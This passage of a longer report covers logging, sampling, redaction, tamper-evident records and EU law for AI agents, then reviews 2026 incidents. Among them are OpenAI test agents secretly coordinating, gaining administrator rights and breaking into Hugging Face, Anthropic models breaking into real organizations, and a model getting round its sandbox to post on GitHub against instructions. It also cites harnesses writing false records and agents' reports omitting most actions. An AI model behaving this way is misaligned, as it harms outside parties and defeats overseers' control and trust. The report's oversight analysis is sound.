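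Much of the excess data is repetition. When an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times, LangGraph left 323 MB on disk because it saved the full history at every step. Yu and colleagues also tried storing each block of text once and replacing the repeats with references, which shrank the saved data by a factor of 5 to 33 and still let them rebuild the same conversations.

They also measured one working deployment, which prepares supply-chain quotes. The median task left 715 KB of data, and the 90th percentile was 81 MB. A single quoting task left 131 MB, of which only 2.6 MB was finished work. The sample was only eight tasks, but it shows why a company shouldn't plan storage from the median. The tasks and their logs took up 442 MB, while multiplying the median by eight would have predicted less than 6 MB.

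Under Cloudflare's prices from October 2026, a paying customer gets 20 million spans a month and pays $0.60 for each further million. If each event in the table above were one span, keeping them all would cost $60 a month at the low end and about $18,000 at the high end. Even at one cent per delegation, the model calls would cost $60,000 a month at the low end and $600,000 at the high end. Sentry, a monitoring vendor, uses this comparison to argue that dropping agent traces to save money makes no sense. Snowflake, which sells storage for such data, reports that some teams still fear they will have to sample or discard it, but gives no figures.

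### Deciding at the start of a trace

Long before AI agents, engineers usually handled large volumes of traces by sampling them, keeping some and discarding the rest. In *head sampling*, the program that starts a trace decides at once whether to keep it, usually by a calculation on the trace identifier, and passes the decision along in the flags of the `traceparent` line. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a busy system can often keep 1 per cent of its traces or fewer and still represent the rest very accurately.

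That is true of averages, such as the share of requests that take over a second, but an investigator usually needs one particular run. If the company in the sales-report case kept 5 per cent of its traces, there would be a 95 per cent chance that it had no trace of the repair. Sampling can also miss rare actions. If agents delete a table by mistake in 3 runs out of 100,000, a 1 per cent sample has only a 3 per cent chance of containing any of them.

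Head sampling can also discard agent activity by accident. Sentry explains on its blog that its software keeps or discards the spans inside a request along with the request itself. A company that keeps 10 per cent of its web requests therefore loses 90 per cent of the model calls made inside web requests, and it can't set a separate rate for those calls. Sentry suggests avoiding this by keeping every request to the web addresses that serve AI features.

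### Deciding after the end

*Tail sampling* postpones the decision whether to keep a trace until a collector has received most of its spans. The collector can then apply rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error or lasts longer than five seconds. It has to hold the spans in memory while it waits, and all the spans of a trace have to reach the same collector.

Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, a version of OpenTelemetry's component, by default waits 30 seconds after a trace's first span arrives before deciding whether to keep the trace. In the example of the sandbox that the platform killed after 300 seconds, the first span would reach the collector at about 247 seconds, so the collector would decide at about 277. By then it would have five finished spans and no errors. The model didn't finish writing its request to schedule the job until 296 seconds, so a rule to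 keep every trace that schedules a job would not have matched this one.

A longer wait needs more memory. An older version of the Grafana documentation gives a default limit of 50,000 traces. If each of 200,000 delegations a day produced 35 traces, about 81 new traces would start every second and reach that limit in about ten minutes. According to SigNoz, another vendor, the collector then drops the oldest traces without evaluating them, and these are likely to include the longest agent runs.

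Grafana also offers an optional waiting period that begins when the root span arrives. This suits agents better because a run's root span normally ends last. But if the platform kills a run, the root span never arrives, so the collector still needs a time limit, and some agent sessions last eight hours.

Even with unlimited memory, no rule about errors or duration would have selected the sales-report run's trace when the run ended. The repair produced no error and wasn't unusually slow, and the wrong totals went out ten hours later.

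### One decision for the whole delegation

The standard tools also keep or drop each trace separately. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) groups spans by trace identifier before it applies any rules, but one delegation can produce many traces. In one of Mishra and Sharad's synthetic workloads, each delegation produced a median of 35 traces.

If a company keeps each of the 35 traces independently with probability 0.1, it will keep 3.5 on average, and the chance of keeping all of them is 10⁻³⁵. Even with a probability of 0.99, the chance of keeping all 35 is only about 70 per cent. At 0.1, the chance of keeping at least one is 97 per cent, so an investigator will usually find something and may mistake it for a record of the whole task.

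The repair is to decide once per delegation. Let *H(d)* be a hash that turns the delegation's identifier *d* into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let *p* be the share to keep. Every program keeps its spans if

*H(d) < p*

All programs calculate the same number from the same identifier, so they make the same choice without communicating. With *p* = 0.1, the chance of a complete record rises from 10⁻³⁵ to 10 per cent, while the average volume stays the same. A sub-agent with its own delegation has to use the original delegation's identifier. In the gateway example, work under `del_42` would follow the decision for its parent, `del_41`. A program that never receives the identifier can't take part.

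This makes the kept records complete, but it still discards the records of nine out of ten delegations. It also works badly for long grants. If an engineer authorizes an agent to handle support requests for a year, the company will keep either all of that year's records or none of them.

A company can instead sample parts of a trace. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) criticizes keeping or discarding whole traces and proposes selecting individual spans. For agents, a sensible version would keep the identifiers, tool names, permissions and results of every action, which take little space, and sample only the long texts. OpenTelemetry also suggests sending the traces that a sampler rejects to cheap storage. Searching them would be slower, but they would still be available when someone noticed the wrong totals.

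### Three ways to handle prompts and results

OpenTelemetry describes three ways of handling the text that goes into and comes out of a model.

| Method | Where it fits | Risk for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Don't record the text (the default) | Systems whose operators need only timings and costs | Nobody can see what the model read |
| Store the text on the span | Testing, or production where volume is manageable and the store meets privacy rules | The backend may cut long texts short |
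| Store the text elsewhere and put a reference on the span | Production with large or sensitive texts | The reference leads nowhere if someone deletes the text first |

Storing customers' messages separately from the trace lets a company set different access rules for each. An engineer looking for a slow tool call can then read the trace without seeing the messages.

Recording defaults differ even within one product. Cloudflare's Think framework and its wrapper for the AI SDK library don't store messages or tool results unless the developer turns this on. Flue, another framework that Cloudflare supports, stores messages, instructions, tool arguments and results unless the developer turns this off. Two agents in the same dashboard can therefore have very different records.

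A company that keeps 1 per cent of its traces may still be storing all of its prompts. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a developer can install a hook, a piece of code that uploads text such as prompts to separate storage. The instrumentation should run this hook even if the sampler drops the trace or the settings keep text off spans.

### Personal data and passwords

When the sub-agent reads a few rows of the orders table to learn its columns, the result may include customers' names and addresses, which then appear in the input of every later model call. Similarly, if an agent lists a machine's environment variables to find out why a script fails, any passwords or secret keys among them appear in the tool's result and in every later prompt.

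Yu and colleagues measured this kind of copying by searching for fragments of the input documents in the saved files. Under LangGraph, the average fragment appeared 8.1 times. Anyone who has to delete a customer's data must find every copy. A plain text search may miss some, because many programs save text in an escaped form that can turn the name "Zoë" into `Zo\u00eb`.

Storing each block only once leaves fewer copies to find, but makes deletion harder when two runs share a block. Removing one run's reference leaves the data in place, while removing the block damages the other run's record. Yu and colleagues left deletion out of their test system and list it as a problem that a production version would have to solve.

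### Redaction and lost evidence

Redaction removes private details before or after storage. The simplest method replaces each detail with a fixed mark, which can destroy evidence. In the sales-report case, the investigator needs to know that two sales columns reached the model. Masking customers' names does no harm there, but masking every number would hide the difference between sales before and after refunds, which the sub-agent could have noticed in the rows.

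A keyed hash preserves more information. The software computes a code from each customer's number and a secret key, so the same customer always gets the same code. An investigator can then see that the agent read one customer's record and changed another's, without learning who either customer was. The key is necessary because an ordinary hash of a short value is easy to reverse. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match.

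Either method changes the saved input, so rerunning the model on it no longer reproduces the original situation exactly. The replacement probably won't affect a choice between two columns, but it might affect how an agent sorts complaints by reading them.

Encryption avoids this loss for as long as the company keeps the key. The company can encrypt each run's text under a separate key, give the key only to approved investigators, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. Every copy encrypted with that key then becomes unreadable, including those in backups. But the company can't easily remove one person's text from a run, because destroying the key removes everyone's. It must also store a separate copy of any block that appears in several runs, because each run has its own key.

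Redaction software can miss things too. It can recognize a card number by its pattern, but it has no pattern to look for in a customer's remark about a neighbour's illness. The only sure way to keep a text's contents out of the log is not to record the text, but then no one can find out what the model read.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The duties would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but almost certainly not the sales-report agent.

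| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must do the same with the logs under its control |

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

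Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, but mostly doesn't specify what they must contain. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It doesn't clearly require logs to include an agent's prompts, reasoning or permissions. It doesn't mention sampling either, but a provider that discards 99 per cent of its traces would have trouble arguing that it had kept its logs. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data.

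Six months is also much longer than some products keep traces. Cloudflare stores them for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan, so a company with a high-risk agent there would have to export its logs.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and may keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. People can ask for their data to be erased, but the company can refuse if another law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise.

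A company can most easily reconcile the two laws by keeping records of an agent's actions longer than the texts it read. It might keep identifiers, tool calls and permissions for six months or more, and delete the full prompts after thirty days. If the agent screens job applicants, the remaining log would show that it rejected someone in March but not what it had read about her. It is unsettled whether such a log satisfies Article 12.

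### Who besides the operator can read the record?

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures: identifiers that show others when they are dealing with an agent, monitoring while the agent works, and activity logs for later investigation. It also warns that such measures could harm privacy and concentrate power among those who collect the data.

As of 2026, the logs exist, but the operator usually controls access to them. Customers of hosted agents have gained the most. They can get traces from Anthropic and OpenAI, although both companies decide what the traces contain. If a customer sends its traces to an outside vendor's backend, the vendor also holds any prompts in them.

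Researchers and auditors need the operator's permission to see records, and often get only metadata. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) analyses 121 million model calls from Microsoft 365, using token counts, times and model names but no requests or answers. Its data can show how heavily people use the agents, but not whether the agents did the right thing. A trace is planned for public release.

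Yu and colleagues had a similar arrangement with the supply-chain company. Their software exported sizes, file counts and how often the agent used each type of tool, while messages, file names and customer data stayed inside the company. They could report that one task involved 184 model calls, but nobody could use their data to check the quote. Outside investigators sometimes get more data after an incident, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

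The most open records come from benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs used to compare coding agents, has a public leaderboard that requires entrants to publish their agents' trajectories. Yu and colleagues could compare 108 of the 134 submissions, with trajectories ranging from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB per repair. These records are easier to publish because the tasks come from public code and involve no customers.

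Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 21 will let an authority that gives its reasons demand a provider's automatically generated logs, to the extent that the provider controls them. An agent's actions may be spread over the logs of a model provider, a sandbox platform and several tools, so one request may not produce a full record of them.

People affected by an agent have the weakest access to its logs. Under the GDPR, a customer whose order an agent changed can ask the company for a copy of her personal data, which may include parts of the log. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles some people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them, but not to the log itself. People get the data or the explanation only if they ask, and a customer who sees only a changed order may not know that an agent was involved. With the identifiers that Chan and colleagues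 discussed, she would have known, but no standard in general use requires them.

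## How can anyone tell that the record is complete and unaltered?

Suppose someone investigating the wrong sales totals has collected every log and found one scheduled job. The sub-agent may have created a second job that no component recorded, or someone may have deleted the second job's entry. Tamper-evident logging, the usual protection against deletion, does not help if the job was never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) borrows two terms from financial auditing. *Occurrence* means that the recorded events happened, and *completeness* means that the record includes every event.

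Records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, 19 of 28 runs lost tool calls this way or because the harness rejected an argument, yet the saved records looked orderly. Operating system logs can also lose events. In tests reported in *Ellipsis* (2022), Linux's standard audit system dropped entries when a drone's control program ran more than 100 times a second, because a buffer filled up.

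### Why an empty log is ambiguous

If the scheduler's log has no entries between four and five o'clock, either nothing happened or the logging had stopped. Sequence numbers help a little, because a log that skips from entry 18 to entry 20 is missing entry 19. But they don't reveal events that never got a number or the loss of the last few entries.

A *heartbeat* is an entry that a recorder writes at regular intervals even when it has nothing else to report. AWS's CloudTrail log has something similar. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, it delivers a signed summary of its log files every hour, including hours without any activity. If each heartbeat also gives the latest sequence number, an investigator can distinguish three cases:

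| Heartbeat at 16:00 | Heartbeat at 17:00 | Entries in between | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest entry 20 | Latest entry 20 | None | The recorder was running and recorded nothing |
| Latest entry 20 | Latest entry 21 | None | Entry 21 is missing |
| Latest entry 20 | Absent | None | Unknown |

A missing heartbeat may just be late. CloudTrail's summaries can arrive out of order after a delivery problem, so its record can temporarily look broken. A heartbeat also shows only that the recorder was running, not that every action reached it. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that if an agent bypasses a gateway, their records contain no direct sign of it.

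Claims that the record can't settle need their own label, because an investigator who has to choose between "happened" and "didn't happen" will sometimes guess. Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. In one of their constructed cases, an agent sends an email that requires a grant, but a storage migration has destroyed the grant log for that hour. The investigator should answer "undecidable" and name the lost log. Steps such as approvals raise the same problem, since a missing approval may mean that nobody gave one or that nobody recorded it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests marking the start and end of each phase, but treats this as an open problem.

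### Comparing records from different writers

Careful reading is a poor way to find out whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether the records had been altered. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals.

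An investigator does better with a second record from a component that the harness doesn't control.

| Second record | Mismatch with the agent's trace that needs an explanation |
|---|---|
| Gateway log | A tool call appears in only one of them |
| Kernel or host record | A process or connection has no tool call behind it |
| Model provider's usage count | The provider counted 53 model calls and the trace has 50 |
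| Target service's audit log | The service made a change that no tool call requested |

Sending one trace to two backends produces two copies of the same record, so neither can be used to verify the other. The agent's own report is no substitute for an independent record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 sessions and found that the reports mentioned an average of 9.4 per cent of the agents' actions. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims.

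Dai and colleagues tested the comparison with a ledger outside the harness that logged all traffic with the model, every process and every changed file. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating items missing from the record as omissions and items found only in the record as inventions or alterations. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed beforehand, the software found 64 of 66 planted changes. On 84 unaltered records, the search for inventions raised no false alarms, and the only omissions reported were SWE-agent's lost calls.

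On a second set of runs, it found 109 of 115 changes but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Dai and colleagues reduced these false alarms to one by adding exceptions after they had read the records, so the first set of runs is better evidence. All the tasks lasted seven minutes or less, and a single operator ran them.

The company that runs the ledger could also rewrite it, so Dai and colleagues compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched exactly. A usage count is a weaker check because it can show that calls are missing but not what they contained.

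### An example: 40 writes or 43?

Suppose that a gateway records 40 writes to the orders database in one day, while the database's audit log contains 43 under the agents' account. The investigator should match individual entries by request identifier before comparing totals, using each entry only once. If 38 match, two entries appear only at the gateway and five only in the database, so seven entries need an explanation even though the totals differ by three.

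| Possible explanation | Found only in | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The logs cover slightly different periods | Either | Search a few minutes beyond both ends |
| A lost identifier prevented a match | Both, one entry each | Compare times and contents |
| One tool call caused several writes, perhaps through a rule stored in the database | Database | Group the writes by transaction |
| Software behind the gateway retried a call | Database | Look for a repeated idempotency key |
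| A person or a scheduled job used the same account | Database | Check the client's address and program name |
| The agent connected directly, for instance from a shell command | Database | Check the kernel or host record |
| The gateway dropped an entry | Database | Check its sequence numbers and heartbeats |
| The database refused the write, or never received it | Gateway | Check the reply and the database's error log |
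| The database's log lost or delayed an entry | Gateway | Read the data itself |

Suppose a stored rule made two of the five database entries, a retry made one, and an engineer using the account made another. The fifth has no client address. The investigator should report its origin as unknown, because a shared account doesn't show that an agent made the write. Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a similar case, where a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log contains three.

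### Estimating what both recorders missed

Readers can't tell from a single record how much it covers, as Google's engineers found with Dapper. Zhao and colleagues prove a related point, that a log alone can't establish a claim such as "every email had a grant" if the harness can leave emails out of it. For any history in which the claim is true, there is a second that differs only by one unlogged email without a grant. Both histories produce the same log, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both, and "supported" would be wrong for the second.

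Two recorders make an estimate possible. Biologists estimate a fish population by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first recorder has *n₁* actions, the second has *n₂*, and *m* appear in both, the *capture-recapture* estimate of the total is

*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Suppose a gateway records 40 actions, a host monitor records 30, and 24 appear in both records. The gateway recorded 24 of the monitor's 30 actions, or 80 per cent. If it also recorded 80 per cent of all actions, the total would be 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two records together contain 46 different actions, so both recorders would have missed about four. With numbers this small, chance alone could shift the estimated total by about five.

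*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) lists several conditions the method needs. Both recorders must cover the same fixed set of actions, without duplicates or irrelevant entries, and the investigator must match their entries correctly. If the investigator missed four of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise from 50 to 60.

The recorders must also miss actions independently of each other, which is the condition most likely to fail for agents. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that two lists can become dependent when some items are harder for both to catch. Suppose an agent takes 80 actions in quiet periods and 20 in sudden bursts, and each recorder catches 90 per cent of the quiet actions but only 10 per cent of the burst actions. Each records 74 actions, and about 65 of these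 appear in both records. The formula then gives a total of 84 instead of the true 100, and implies that about one action is missing from both records when 17 are.

Actions that neither recorder can capture are a worse problem, because the estimate leaves them out entirely. If the agent took 20 more actions in a remote browser that neither recorder covers, all three counts would stay the same, and so would the estimate. The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the recorders capture different kinds of actions, such as a gateway that records tool calls and a monitor that catches mostly shell commands, because they share few entries. The method comes from ecology and public health, and using it on agent logs would first require tests with a known number of actions.

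### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A *hash chain* protects entries that a recorder has already written. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies the idea to agent runs, it began with Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

```
h1 = H(0,  "read orders table")
h2 = H(h1, "edit report script")
h3 = H(h2, "schedule job at 02:00")
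```

If someone later changes the second entry, its text no longer produces *h2*. Replacing *h2* breaks *h3*, so the person has to recalculate every later hash, which anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an audit chain for agents' tool calls, notes that such a rewrite is detectable only if someone has kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain, because *h1* and *h2* are still correct.

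Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed this problem for machines that an attacker might take over. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the earlier conference version, give these steps:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine first share a secret key, *A₀*.
2. For entry *j*, the logging machine uses the current key *Aⱼ* to compute an authentication code over the latest chain value. Nobody can produce this code without the key.
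3. The machine computes the next key, *Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)*, and permanently erases *Aⱼ*.

A hash can't be reversed, so an attacker who breaks in after entry 20 finds the key for entry 21 but can't work out the earlier keys. The attacker can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine can calculate every key from *A₀*, so it can check the whole log on receipt. A final closing entry shows that nobody has cut off the end.

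Schneier and Kelsey also state that once attackers control the machine, they can log whatever they like. They add that cryptography can reveal deletions but not prevent them, and can reveal them only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted one.

### Keys and storage outside the agent's reach

An agent with a shell could read a key stored in its own sandbox, so newer designs keep the key somewhere else. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate component signs both each request to a service and a record of that request, using a key that the agent never uses. Each request carries the latest hash of the chain, so every service ends up with a copy of that hash. Edits to local files don't pass through this component. The harness can report them, but its reports are labeled in the record as coming from the harness.

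In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request writes the record. After handling the request, the service signs an encrypted receipt and submits it to a public-style log, where the agent's owner can find it later. The log covers only services that take part.

Storage can also protect a log. The recorder gets permission to add entries but not to change or delete them, and the storage service refuses deletions until a fixed date. Schneier and Kelsey mention older equivalents, such as writable CDs and a printer attached to a networked computer. But if the company that runs the agents also controls the storage, outsiders still have to trust the company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out about append-only logs.

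Checking a long chain means recalculating it entry by entry. A *Merkle tree* shortens the check by hashing each entry, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To show that entry 3 of 8 belongs to the tree, the log's operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. A verifier combines these with the hash of entry 3 and compares the result with the root. In a log of a million entries, proving that one belongs takes only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one. *Right to History* (2026) applies such trees to agents' actions, following Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify websites. People who check the log must also compare roots with each other, because the operator could show them different versions.

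CloudTrail uses a chain in production. Each hourly summary contains hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous summary. An AWS tool checks the chain backwards and reports any period it can't verify. If a customer switches validation off for a week, CloudTrail creates no summaries for the log files delivered that week, and switching it back on doesn't fill the gap.

These methods can still work after personal data is deleted. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each text instead of the text itself, so a company can erase the text and still verify the chain.

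### What a valid chain leaves open

A valid chain, checked against a hash that someone else holds, proves that nobody has changed the covered entries since that person received the hash. It doesn't prove that the entries were true or complete when the recorder wrote them. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to aider, another coding harness, and making it write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, but comparison with the outside ledger exposed the false records every time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, excludes completeness from its goals.

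Few agents have even the weaker protection. Dai and colleagues examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes that log.

A second record can also contain the same false information as the first. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record. The ledger of model traffic then contained the same false result. The ledger of processes exposed it in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it had stored the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. An exit code wouldn't expose the error in the sales report, because the script finished normally even though it used the wrong column.

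## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about visibility?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the intrusion within days but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know they had attacked anyone. The companies needed another week to connect their records.

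The table compares this attack with other incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed. All of them happened during tests of AI models.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | By 13 July; of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July; of OpenAI's role on 21 July |
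| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, unless one of the victims was earlier | Between 23 and 30 July | Two of the three hadn't noticed before Anthropic did | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | Anthropic | August or later | Anthropic has since told them | After 31 August |
| An OpenAI model's unauthorized post on GitHub, a code-sharing site | Some weeks before 20 July | Unclear; outsiders saw the post before OpenAI closed it | Soon after the post | At once, because the post was public | 20 July |

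### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the same attack

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first leak of internal data from a Hugging Face production server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. By then the company had informed law enforcement but still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

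The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts. Agent activity inside OpenAI that day had triggered the alert, not the attack on Hugging Face. While following it up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

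The credentials, the account and the server name therefore served as a trace identifier, although nobody had recorded them for that purpose. The discovery also depended on the alert of 19 July. If the agents had done nothing suspicious inside OpenAI after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out, unless Hugging Face had independently followed up the server name.

### Warnings that OpenAI already had

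OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other, but many installed software from the same internal server, and some had begun leaving messages there for other agents. OpenAI later investigated and dated the first message to 12 May.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the message exchange |
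| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The software server had failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on it | OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |

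On 8 July, agents found another way to reach the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. How obvious those signals were at the time depends on how many other alerts staff were handling, and a list of only the important alerts can't show that. But missing telemetry doesn't explain the delay, because responders had connected the messages to the test by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Nobody treated this as a reason to stop the test.

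### Transcripts that nobody had read

Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. According to the news site The State of AI, Anthropic says two of the three organizations hadn't noticed the break-ins.

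The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but the search began on 23 July, and Anthropic published its findings a week later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that nobody had found them sooner because the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, although it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran.

The three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs. Anthropic doesn't say how large its samples were, but a random sample of 1 per cent of the runs would have had only a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six.

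The search also missed an incident. It covered the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but the AI agent that looked for these runs overlooked one set. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

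The wider search is much better evidence, but it could still miss a run whose transcript didn't show that the model had reached the internet. Network logs would be an independent check. Greg Casar (2026), a US congressman, asked Anthropic in September whether anyone had collected such logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He had asked before, and complained that Anthropic's first reply didn't address the question.

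Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could also correct its first explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning text described the real internet as a simulation. It later restarted the models from points in the saved transcripts and changed the evidence they saw, much as in the column-swapping test described earlier. It now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' own account.

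A single transcript can be misleading about a model's behavior. In one run, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted that run, the model continued the attack in most of the new attempts.

### Incidents that came to light sooner

OpenAI noticed some unwanted behaviour much faster when it was watching a few runs. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only in the company's chat. The public contest it was working on asked for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and posted them there.

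OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Those citations let anyone trace this agent's later effects, which are usually the hardest part of a run to reconstruct. OpenAI says it found such problems early because it limited and monitored the model's use, but doesn't say how many it may have missed.

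In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's own tests. According to Anthropic, the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A tester who knows that a model can reach the internet has a reason to check what it does there. Anthropic lacked that reason in its own cases because it believed there was no internet access.

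### What METR could reconstruct

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July.

They worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and full reasoning text of one agent. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

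One agent had used the board to hand out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. This resembled a chain of delegation, except that no person had granted any of the authority. Neither the transcripts nor an ordinary trace would have shown the pattern so clearly. Each agent had its own task, so no parent span connected it to the others.

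METR also used the two records to estimate coverage. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent of that activity, because most had small gaps. Some gaps arose when a container reset erased recent entries from an agent's transcript, but the messages survived because the board was on another machine. This check can't find agents that communicated only elsewhere, and METR did find some agents exchanging files through outside services.

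The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated when each action happened. It could check its method against only 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. It also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but couldn't rule it out.

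Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of tokens each, so METR gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The model made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident that investigators would have noticed.

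### How the accounts compare

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
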